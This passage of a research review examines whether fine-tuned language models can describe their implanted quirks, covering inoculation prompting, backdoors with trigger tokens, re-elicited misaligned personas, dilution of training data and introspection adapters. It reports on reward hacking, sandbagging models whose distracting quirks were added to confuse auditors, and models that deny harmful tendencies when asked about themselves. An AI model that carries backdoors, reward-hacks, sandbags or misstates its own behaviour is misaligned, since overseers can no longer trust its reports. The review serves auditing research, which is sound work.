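| Code with a backdoor | It is evil, but only when an unusual token appears | Strong |
| Code with a backdoor | It has an unusual behavior, but only when an unusual token appears | Strong |
| Code with a backdoor | It is malicious and evil | Weak |
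| Code with a backdoor | Its fine-tuning will give it an unusual behavior | Weak |

The prompt about users who ask for code was a control. It closely resembled the prompt about subtle errors but didn't mention the errors, and it gave no protection. The researchers could disarm the backdoor just by saying that some unusual token mattered. They didn't need to know the trigger or which examples contained it. Tan and colleagues relate this to the finding that models can sometimes report having a backdoor.

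Wichers and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In one, the model learned from solutions to math problems in which the user's guess was always right, so it could learn either to do the math or just to agree with the user. In another, it learned from programs written to pass particular tests without solving the general problem. Asking for the bad behavior during training made it less common afterwards, and the models still learned most of the useful skill. But developers must know in advance which behavior they want to prevent, and some of the models trained this way complied more readily with harmful requests.

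MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a version that used reinforcement learning in a setting close to commercial training. They told models that reward hacking was acceptable while the models learned to do it. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent and that Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches models to associate cheating with misalignment, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. This explanation is close to the persona view, because the same behavior has different effects depending on what it implies about the assistant.

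### Less to learn, or less to conclude

The researchers who introduced inoculation prompting mainly favor a different explanation, which doesn't require the model to have a self-concept. Training changes a model less when the model was already likely to give the training responses. If the prompt already makes the model speak Spanish, training on Spanish answers puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish in general. Wichers and colleagues found support for this in their own data, where prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training tended to protect better against learning it.

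*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the original model gives response y to input x under prompt C. If C₀ is a neutral prompt and Cₛ the inoculation prompt, then

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

measures how much more likely the inoculation prompt makes the response. Let q(y | x) be the probability of the response in the training data. The training signal under the neutral prompt, apart from a term that doesn't affect what the model learns, is

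r = β log[q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, C₀)],

where β is a constant. Replacing C₀ with Cₛ changes the signal to r − βA, so whatever the prompt explains, training no longer has to.

As a made-up example, suppose the original model starts an answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 under a neutral prompt and 0.9 under the Spanish instruction. A is then ln 900, or about 6.8, and the loss on starting in Spanish falls from 6.9 to 0.1. The loss on the capitals stays the same, so the model still learns to use them.

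This account covers cases that the persona view does little to explain. Answering in Spanish is almost no evidence of whether an assistant is honest or careless, yet inoculation works on Spanish too. The persona view might still describe what happens with insecure code, where training without inoculation would give the model a generally bad character. Tan and colleagues suggest as much, since they think the model detects malicious intent in the data and the prompt explains this intent away.

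The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gives the model a strange outside reason for its behavior, because it tells the model that it is evil in thousands of examples. If the model believed this about itself, inoculation should make its self-concept worse. On the persona view, the model must treat the evil assistant as a separate role that ends when the prompt is gone. An experiment with invented characters suggests that models can do this. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to respond in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with one of these sentences as the prompt. The Bob prompt protected against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, while the Alice prompt protected less well against capitals. The model could evidently tie the Spanish to the role of Bob. But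 the first round of training had also made Spanish expected from Bob, so the surprise account predicts the same result.

The two accounts differ over prompts that make a behavior understandable without making it more likely. The prompt about an unspecified "unusual behavior" is nearly such a prompt. It could hardly have led the original model to write insecure code, yet it disabled the backdoor. Wichers and colleagues also found that some prompts protected a base model that had ignored the same prompts before training. The surprise account makes both results hard to explain, at least if surprise at the start of training is what matters. However, the model could quickly learn to expect the behavior whenever the prompt appears, and the pressure would then fall.

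*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examines this process directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on data in which an assistant gives evil answers. Inoculation prompts reduced the loss on these answers and weakened the training signal that would otherwise have pushed the activations toward an "evil" persona direction. That weakening could not by itself explain why inoculation protected the model. The researchers also tested preventative steering, which adds the evil direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Steering could protect the model even when it raised the loss, so making the data less surprising is not the only way to keep a model from acquiring a trait. Steering also reduced evil answers in models that already gave them. Inoculation did not, although other researchers have found that it did so in different settings. Grant and colleagues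 conclude that how inoculation works is still unknown.

### A habit tied to the prompt

A less encouraging possibility is that the model learns the whole behavior but shows it mainly on prompts like those in training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) calls this conditionalization. A trait is conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, prompts with that pattern bring out the trait much more strongly than a varied set of other prompts does. If so, any fixed sentence might work as an inoculation, whatever it means.

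The experiments tested irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus or an introduction to a perfume designer, across seven setups. In some setups, these prompts partly or completely suppressed a trait. One irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a prompt describing general misalignment had no effect. Training with one standard system prompt and testing with another also reduced emergent misalignment. Inoculation could suppress wanted traits too. When the data taught a model to speak French and be playful, a fixed prompt meant to inoculate against playfulness also suppressed the French.

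Using thousands of rephrasings of that prompt restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. But in most other setups, rephrasing also brought back much of the unwanted trait, as one would expect if the fixed wording had been partly responsible for suppressing it. The evidence is mixed, though, since irrelevant prompts did not suppress Spanish or capitals. Each result also comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model.

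Grant and colleagues found that neither random sentences nor prompts about other traits protected their models from evil data, so conditionalization cannot fully explain their results. They picked one of five prompts at random for each example, and they report that the number of prompts, the length of training and the rank of the LoRA adapter all affect the outcome. A single sentence repeated thousands of times is an easy cue to learn, so conditionalization may be strongest when every example uses the same prompt.

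### Bringing the trait back

Inoculated models can misbehave under prompts that look harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tested it with other system prompts. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers from this model, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

When the researchers returned to the educational dataset, models trained on it still seemed harmless when asked ordinary questions. But when the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. A version trained on secure code almost never did, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data did so only 0.3 percent of the time. The innocent reason had therefore mostly confined GPT-4.1's bad character to prompts that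 resembled the training data, rather than preventing the model from learning it.

In one of their experiments, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When the researchers used that format to ask "What is your name?", GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31 percent of replies. They then trained ten models with an added inoculation instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction at test time, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so in at most 1 percent of replies. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the identity in some models. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the identity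 more cleanly, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that similarity in the model's internal state predicts these triggers better than similarity of words or meaning. Prompts brought back more of a suppressed behavior when they put the model in a state closer to the one it had been in during inoculated training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

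*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that adds a new token for "quarantine" to the training prompts. Without a cue, misalignment was 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. The word "quarantine" raised these rates to 0.51 and 0.37, and "simulation" raised them to 0.43 and 0.33. Negating the original prompt often failed to prevent the behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes training on clean examples with other prompts, including direct negations of the inoculation prompt, to narrow the triggers.

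Commercial training may leave weaker triggers. Developers often train a model on responses it produced itself under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt already accounts for them. When Dubiński and colleagues did this with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time once they restored the prompt, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's responses. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4 percent in the standard setup to 3.1 percent.

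These results change how the original test should be interpreted. Reframing the data often keeps the behavior out of the model's default character, as the persona view predicts, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from learning the behavior. The behavior may become part of another character that appears under the right prompt, much as Betley and colleagues' models had one secret word for their default character and another for Quanta-Lingua.

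### Training a model to recognize itself

A more direct test is to change a model's self-concept and see whether its misalignment changes. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first asked the original models and harmfully fine-tuned versions "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave nearly the same answer each time. Most of the fine-tuned ones gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, keeping its usual identity unless the researchers told it to answer as a Python string. That fits the earlier finding that insecure-code models often describe themselves as ordinary assistants.

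Most of the harmful models also lost the ability to recognize their own writing. Given two summaries of a news article, one their own and one by Claude, they picked their own only about half the time. The researchers then trained models on 2,000 such pairs with the correct answers. In a GPT-4.1 model trained on odd tastes, this cut average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice or general knowledge questions worked about as well, so the repair did not depend on the data being about identity.

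Self-recognition training had a clearer advantage when it came before the harmful data. On GPT-4.1, it was the only prior training that improved all four measures of misalignment. Across the other models and datasets, it was not always the best, but it never made misalignment substantially worse. Training first on correct financial or medical advice sometimes did, as in Qwen2.5-32B, where either kind of advice increased the misalignment caused by later training on risky financial advice.

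To see whether a damaged identity contributes to misalignment, Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs with random answers. This training made misalignment worse in both open models, whether it came before or after the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure them. Training on random answers to any question might do some harm, so a version with an unrelated task would show whether confusion about identity is responsible.

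Their experiment with identity prompts has a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-32B has a default system prompt that begins "You are Qwen", which standard software adds to training data that lack one. Removing it during harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment on all three datasets, by more than half for risky financial advice. Tagade and colleagues infer that emergent misalignment needs a coherent character to act on. But removing the prompt also makes training less like testing, and the conditionalization experiments show that such a mismatch alone can reduce misalignment.

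They also tried mixing answers to questions about the model itself into the harmful data. For GPT-4.1 trained on odd tastes, this worked better than inoculation prompting, though it required up to 50 percent more data. Combining the two methods worked best and also reduced misbehavior under prompts related to the inoculation prompt. The same methods helped less with insecure code, which had not changed the model's stated identity. Self-description seems more closely connected to misalignment for some kinds of training data than for others.

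### What inoculated models might say about themselves

No published experiment appears to ask inoculated models to describe their trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues came closest when they asked for a name, but a name doesn't describe behavior. Tagade and colleagues asked "Who are you?" only after harmful fine-tuning without inoculation. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend self-ratings as an additional check during and after fine-tuning, but did not test them on inoculated models. If inoculated models describe only their default character, that check could miss the character that the inoculation prompt brings out.

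A good model to test would be one that was trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and still writes insecure code without it. Researchers could ask it whether its code is secure and what kind of AI it is, first without the prompt and then with it. The five views suggest different answers.

| View | Without the training prompt | With the prompt restored |
|---|---|---|
| A single concept | Calls its code insecure, because that concept still shapes the code | Also calls itself harmful |
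| An overfitted trace | Describes its code less well than an ordinary fine-tuned model, because the prompt left less for a trace to add | Names the theme that the prompt supplies |
| A changed self-concept | Calls itself trustworthy and may call its code secure | Admits to both insecure code and bad intentions |
| Latent knowledge | Mentions nothing unusual, but an introspection adapter brings out the habit | Describes the habit more readily |
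| Simpler causes | Describes itself and other AI systems in the same way | Repeats the prompt, as an untrained model would |

The most informative result would be a model that writes insecure code by default and calls it secure, but calls it insecure when given the training prompt. This would show that the habit and the self-description can change separately, even though ordinary fine-tuning changes them together. If the model called its code insecure both with and without the training prompt, that would instead suggest it had learned a narrow concept of insecure code.

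The questions could interfere, however. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code can bring back its broad misalignment, so asking about the security of its code might also elicit the character that the researchers wanted to exclude. The "malicious, evil" prompt also supplies the answer to any question about character. An irrelevant training prompt, such as a fact about Venus, would avoid that problem in the setups where such prompts suppress the trait. If a model called itself harmful only after reading that fact, the description could not have come from the wording of the prompt.

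## Whether diluted quirks can still be described

Unlike inoculation, which changes the apparent reason for a behavior, dilution changes how much of the training data shows it. Researchers mix the unchanged quirk examples into a larger body of unrelated data. Most of the models discussed so far learned their quirk from data in which at least half of the examples showed it. If a model could still describe a quirk that appeared in one example out of twenty, self-description would not depend on narrow training. If the model kept the behavior but could no longer describe it, the good results on model organisms would depend heavily on how researchers make those models.

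The five views predict different effects of dilution. On the overfitting view, the model's description of its quirk depends on a trace that worsens the model's predictions on unrelated text. Dilution should therefore weaken the description early, perhaps while the model still shows the quirk as often as before. On the single-concept view, the same internal change produces both the description and the behavior, so dilution should weaken them together.

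On the persona view, the kind of data matters more than the amount. A web page about football is no evidence about the assistant's character, so it multiplies the odds by one in the Bayesian formula, and adding any number of such pages should not change the self-description. Conversations in which the assistant behaves normally are evidence of a normal assistant, so they should weaken the self-description. On the latent-knowledge view, the knowledge should last as long as the behavior does, though the model may need an adapter to report it. If the apparent self-knowledge is only a concept that influences every answer, a diluted model's ratings of itself and of other people should return to normal together.

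### Mixing web text into the false-fact data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a dilution experiment, though it measures the trace and not self-description. Minder and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on 40,000 documents about one of three sets of false facts: the baking tips, a false result for a Kansas referendum on abortion, and a false account of how a drug won approval. They mixed in up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text, which reduced the documents' share of the data from 100 percent to as little as 33 percent.

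Adding even 4,000 web passages, one for every ten documents, greatly reduced the trace. In the Llama model it fell to the baseline. In the other two models it shrank more gradually, and the Qwen model's activation differences always produced some relevant tokens. With equal amounts of documents and web text, no investigating agent averaged a grade above 2, which requires identifying only the rough topic. With twice as much web text as documents, steering with the trace barely changed how closely the models' replies resembled the training data.

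The web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues measured belief in the facts by averaging three tests: a multiple-choice question with a true and a false option, open questions about the fact, and a comparison in which the model judged whether a true or a false account was more likely. The score fell most in the Llama model, which had also lost its trace fastest. For that model, it is hard to tell whether the web text prevented overfitting or simply prevented learning. The other two models are better evidence for overfitting, because they lost much of the trace but less of the belief. Training Qwen on fewer documents, with no web text, also weakened both the trace and the belief.

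The trace still had some effect after dilution. When Minder and colleagues removed it from the models trained with 80,000 web passages, the loss on the false documents rose about half as much as in the undiluted models. It rose less even though the diluted models had trained for three times as many steps, which had probably moved them further from the original and should have made the removal more disruptive. Removing the trace also slightly raised the loss on web text, whereas it had lowered that loss in two of the three undiluted models. The remaining trace was therefore no longer simple overfitting, and Minder and colleagues think it partly reflected the web text.

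A similar test on harmful-advice models shows more clearly that the trace can shrink without much change in behavior. Minder and colleagues retrained these models with ordinary conversations mixed into the bad medical, financial or sports advice. The trace shrank, but the misalignment hardly changed. Agents that could read the trace still did better than agents that could only chat with the models. Misalignment depended far more on the topic of the advice than on the mixing, with financial advice causing the most and medical advice the least.

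If self-description depends on the trace, these diluted models should describe themselves noticeably worse than the undiluted ones while behaving almost as badly. Minder and colleagues did not ask them to describe themselves. Their experiment on false facts dilutes the training data only until one third of it concerns those facts, which is a very high concentration for a single theme.

### When an always-on bias stops paying

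A simple model shows why small amounts of unrelated text can have such a large effect. In the earlier formula, an always-on bias changes the average loss by (1 − p)c − pg, where p is the quirk's share of the data, g the gain on quirk examples and c the cost on everything else. This is an improvement only if

p > c / (g + c).

The table uses invented values, g = 3 and c = 1, which put the threshold at 25 percent. Negative numbers are improvements. The last column shows the result for a bias that is active only on quirk examples, which changes the loss by −pg.

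| Quirk's share of the data | Always-on bias | Bias active only where relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 91% (one web passage per ten documents) | −2.64 | −2.73 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| 33% | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| 15% | +0.40 | −0.45 |
| 6% | +0.76 | −0.18 |

Below the threshold, the always-on bias is worse than learning nothing, so training should remove it. The conditional version already does better than the always-on bias well above the threshold. Its advantage is (1 − p)c, which is small at a share of 91 percent, but a model can easily tell a document about cakes from a random web page. This may be why the trace fell so sharply after the researchers added only 4,000 passages.

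The model is too simple in treating the bias as either on or off. The original model already predicts web text about as well as it can, so a very weak bias costs almost nothing there. Suppose that a bias of strength a lowers the loss on quirk examples by ga and raises it elsewhere by ca². If the model cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, the best strength is

a = pg / [2(1 − p)c].

This shrinks as p falls but never reaches zero, so a model that is still learning to tell the two kinds apart might keep a faint trace, as Qwen did.

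The conditional version lowers the loss at any share, so a behavior can survive long after the always-on bias has gone. But it gets harder to learn as the share shrinks, because the loss improves less. In the example, the improvement is only 0.18 at a share of 6 percent, compared with 3 for undiluted data.

Whether the model could still describe the behavior probably depends on the question. A question about baking meets the condition, so it activates whatever the model learned about cakes. An open question such as "Is there anything unusual about you?" does not meet the condition, so dilution should hurt answers to open questions first and leave answers to specific ones largely intact.

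Two earlier results fit this prediction. Each secret word belonged to only half of the conversations, but Betley and colleagues' models usually gave the right word for both their usual self and Quanta-Lingua in answer to questions that specified the character. The Gemma model with a risk backdoor could not report the backdoor when the question did not contain the trigger.

AuditBench provides weaker evidence that models can still describe their quirks after some dilution. Half of its demonstration data consisted of ordinary conversations, yet its models often confessed readily. In the experiment on false facts, every investigating agent failed at that same ratio. However, AuditBench's models were much larger than the ones in that experiment, and some had been trained on documents that described the behavior.

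### Chat training and specialist training

Ordinary chat training is an extreme case of mixed data, since it covers thousands of topics and tasks. Minder and colleagues compared three Qwen and Llama chat models with their base versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. In Qwen3 1.7B, one position produced seven Chinese tokens that a grader considered relevant, but these were phrases like "on this basis" and "under the circumstance", which may have nothing to do with chat.

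One weakness of this null result is that the researchers did not have the data the companies had used to train these models. They used a public chat dataset instead and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. "Culinary" is easy to connect to a dataset about cakes, but it is much less clear which words should indicate training to be a helpful assistant. The grader could therefore miss a trace of politeness or thoroughness.

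LoRA is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the narrow models were trained with it, but when Minder and colleagues instead trained every weight of three models on false facts, the trace was slightly stronger.

They also examined three models with intermediate training. Other researchers had adapted copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that can process images, one to biomedical images, one to food, and one to satellite and aerial images. The examples in these datasets were less alike than those in the narrow datasets. The trace was almost absent, but steering still brought out a little of the training subject. An agent given only the decoded tokens and the steered answers described the training better than one that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the trace.

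The first agent did worse when it was allowed to send five prompts of its own. It could send only text, and it often got sidetracked describing pictures in words and asking the model about them. The researchers found a more revealing prompt by hand. When they wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the original model usually declined, while the adapted models often described an image from their specialty. The subject was therefore easy to discover from the models' behavior, even though it had left hardly any trace.

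The lack of a trace after chat training also shows that a model can describe itself without one, since chat models readily say that they are AI assistants and try to be helpful. But their training data probably include such statements, so these self-descriptions are not evidence that the models could describe a tendency they had learned only from examples.

### Quirks in a tenth of the examples

Shenoy and colleagues used much lower shares when they trained models for their introspection adapters. For the "rare quirks" category, they made 100 datasets of 10,000 conversations each and varied the quirk's share between 6 and 15 percent. The rest of each dataset consisted of normal answers to prompts from the same collection. One model trained this way learned to preface its statements with a made-up time of day and weather.

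This kind of dilution differs from adding web text to documents about cakes. When the quirk and the normal answers respond to the same kinds of prompts, nothing tells the model when to show the quirk, so it cannot learn a conditional version. The best it can do is learn how often the quirk occurs. If it gives the quirk a probability q at the start of a reply, its average loss there is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

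which is lowest when q = p. A model trained on a 10 percent share should therefore show the quirk in about a tenth of its replies. An accurate self-description would be "I occasionally mention imaginary weather", and a model that says it doesn't usually do so is right.

A second category hid a harmful behavior among other quirks. Shenoy and colleagues divided 56 such behaviors into four groups of 14.

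| Group | Harmful behavior | Distracting quirks | Normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | None | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 37% (one quirk) | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% (one quirk) | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% (two quirks) | 25% |

In group 4, each model saw, on average, as many examples of each distracting quirk as of the harmful behavior. If a model reported one of those quirks, the report would be true but would count as wrong.

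An adapter for Qwen3-14B trained on seven categories, including rare and hidden quirks, correctly reported held-out behaviors from the training distribution in 64.4 percent of replies. The adapter that scored 77.3 percent on the same model covered neither of those two categories. Diluted quirks may therefore be harder to report, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways, and the averages don't show how well the seven-category adapter did on rare or hidden quirks alone.

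The DPO stage, which trains the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones, helped more with the hidden behaviors than with most other categories. Shenoy and colleagues attribute its general benefit to fewer invented reports. For the hidden behaviors, DPO may also help by teaching the adapter which quirks the researchers want reported when a model has several real ones.

One of the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem, because its creators had added distracting quirks to confuse investigators. With the adapter attached, the model often reported these quirks alongside its sandbagging or instead of it, especially when asked about quirks in general rather than problematic behavior. An auditor would still learn something true about the model, but could easily miss the sandbagging, which matters most.

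The adapters can also learn to recognize a behavior that someone else describes. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training of an adapter that covered rare quirks and five other categories. The adapter then correctly answered more than 90 percent of questions about whether a model had a given behavior. This could help with diluted quirks, which a model might recognize even if it would never mention them unprompted, but the 90 percent figure combines all six categories.

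None of these results shows what happens to unaided self-description as the share falls. Shenoy and colleagues varied the share across models, but they gave each model a different quirk and did not say how the rate of correct reports depended on the share.

### Weak learning or lost self-knowledge

Many of the models with rare quirks never showed their quirk when Shenoy and colleagues tested them, particularly those built on Qwen3-14B. Some may not have learned the quirk, while others may have learned it at its low frequency and, by chance, not shown it during testing. A model that shows a quirk in 6 percent of its replies would have a 29 percent chance of never showing it in 20 test prompts. In either case, a failure to report the quirk is poor evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge.

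Dilution makes this problem hard to avoid because it often weakens learning. Suppose an undiluted model writes insecure code in 80 percent of its programs and estimates 80 percent, while a diluted model writes it in 20 percent and estimates 20 percent. A researcher who compared only the estimates might conclude that dilution had removed most of the model's self-knowledge, even though both estimates were accurate. Self-knowledge would have declined if the diluted model still wrote insecure code 80 percent of the time but estimated 20 percent.

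A good experiment would therefore compare models that show a behavior equally often but learned it from data with different shares of quirk examples. Insecure code would be a suitable behavior because models trained on it can usually describe it without help. Most of the quirks that Shenoy and colleagues studied would not be, since the models reported them so rarely without an adapter that dilution could hardly make things worse. The experiment would need at least four kinds of model:

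| Training data | Unrelated data added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure programs | None | Reproduces the usual result |
| 6,000 insecure programs | 6,000 to 114,000 web passages | Lowers the share, to as little as 5 percent, without adding evidence about the assistant |
| 6,000 insecure programs | The same number of ordinary conversations | Lowers the share and adds evidence of a normal assistant |
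| 6,000 secure programs | The same web passages or conversations | Shows how the model describes itself without the quirk |

The added conversations should contain no programming. If they included secure programs, the model would learn to write insecure code less often, so the researchers would be changing both the behavior and its share of the training data. A separate set of models could test the effect of adding secure programs.

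To match the models' behavior, the researchers could save copies of each model throughout training and pick those that write insecure code in, for example, 60 percent of test programs. The diluted models would probably need more training to reach that rate, so the comparison should also include undiluted models trained for just as long. Each condition would need several training runs, because two models trained on the same data can differ.

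The researchers would then ask each model how often it writes insecure code, whether anything about its behavior is unusual, and how often other AI systems write insecure code. Copies saved at different stages would also let them fit a line for each share,

r = α + βb,

where b is how often a model writes insecure code and r is its own estimate. Weaker learning moves a model down the line but leaves the line where it is. If models lose self-knowledge, β falls toward zero, because their estimates no longer follow their behavior. A change in α alone would mean that all the estimates had shifted up or down, perhaps because the added data had changed how the models talk about themselves in general.

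Measuring the trace in the same models would show whether β falls along with it. Weakening the trace without changing the data would be even better, but this has proved difficult. Minder and colleagues tried removing the trace's directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. A substantial trace formed anyway, and it became harder for agents to use in only one of the three models.

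## Whether models can describe tendencies nobody implanted

Researchers who implant a quirk, even a diluted one, know what a correct self-description would be. With an ordinary model, they have to measure its behavior before they can check its self-description.

### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for single answers in *Looking Inward*. They might ask a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have said "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They asked for a property of the answer so that a model could not succeed by completing the sentence. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

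Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

A model could reach that accuracy by learning patterns from the examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same records. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4 percent of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6 percent of the time. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting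 itself.

The researchers also taught GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which altered its answers to other prompts too. The new data contained no predictions, but the model's predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. If the model had been repeating a memorized description of itself, its predictions would have kept matching the old behavior.

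Binder and colleagues suspect that the model begins to compute its answer and then derives the requested property from that computation. This would explain why their models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

The advantage did not extend to sycophancy either. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5 percent of the time. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge.

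GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so a model that predicts itself better than the other one does may be benefiting from that difference. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with near-twins, such as copies of the open model OLMo that differ only in their random starting weights. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For model A, the direct measure of its preference is

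d_A = log P_A(s₁) − log P_A(s₂),

where P_A is the probability that A gives to each sentence. A second measure, m_A, comes from asking A which sentence is better English. If A can introspect, m_A should follow d_A more closely than it follows d_B, even when B is almost the same model.

Models showed no special ability to predict their own behavior in any of the analyses, which covered 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Similar models predicted one another better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The correlation between a model's answers and what its probabilities implied never exceeded 0.25. The models judged grammar well, so they had understood the questions. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result, even with random strings of words that have no right continuation.

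These two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models without further training, while Binder and colleagues trained theirs to predict themselves. That training may connect a model's computation to its reports in a way that ordinary models lack. Song and colleagues also suggest that Betley and colleagues' models could describe insecure code without this connection because pretraining text may already link unsafe code with descriptions of it. This explanation is close to the single-concept view.

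### Rates across many situations

Auditors usually need to know how often a model does something and when, and rarely the second character of an answer. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested questions about how often and when with nine evaluations, which cover demographic bias, sycophancy, exam accuracy, reward hacking, use of forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, sabotage-like behavior in a simulated workplace, and two aspects of how an airline's customer service agent handles requests that company policy forbids.

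Each evaluation is divided into conditions, which for sycophancy are academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict how often it shows the behavior in each condition, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that gives the same number for every condition scores zero. They counted twelve models: six small and medium-sized ones, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three counted once with reasoning and once without.

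| Information available | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
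| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured rates | Nobody; the rates are averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the general question worked about as well as the personal one. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at interpreting records than some of the models it was compared with. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records, and each did no better with its own records than with another model's.

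The models might also behave so similarly that there was nothing individual to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was with

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The result was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. A failure on those two evaluations reveals little. For demographic bias, however, it was 0.76, and there the models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of −0.11 with their behavior.

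When the models had seen the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with that of other models. After the researchers accounted for the other models' average behavior, the answers still correlated at 0.12 with the models' own behavior, mainly because of demographic bias and sycophancy. This remaining correlation may reflect a small component specific to each model, but it need not be self-knowledge, because the other models' average might miss a general pattern that a careful reader of the items could spot.

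### What the word "you" changes

Asking models about themselves did change the size of their estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. When models had the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking models about themselves raised the estimate instead.

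This is partly because the two questions lead to different kinds of answers. When asked whether "you" would do something harmful, models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and put the rate at exactly zero, whereas they estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. On the forbidden-tools evaluation, models answering from a description denied the behavior almost uniformly, and their estimates averaged 42 points too low.

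A fuller explanation of the test could make this worse. One Gemini model predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75 percent when given a vague description, but zero when told that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer to get more points.

If models knew their individual tendencies but avoided admitting them, they should reveal more when a question makes admission easier. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique in which the respondent says only how many behaviors on a list apply. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives an estimate of its rate. Across four evaluations, the correlation between these estimates and actual behavior was 0.00. Using slang and remarking that models do this all the time did get one model to give informative answers about forbidden tools (a correlation of 0.47), but the same wording failed on the other models.

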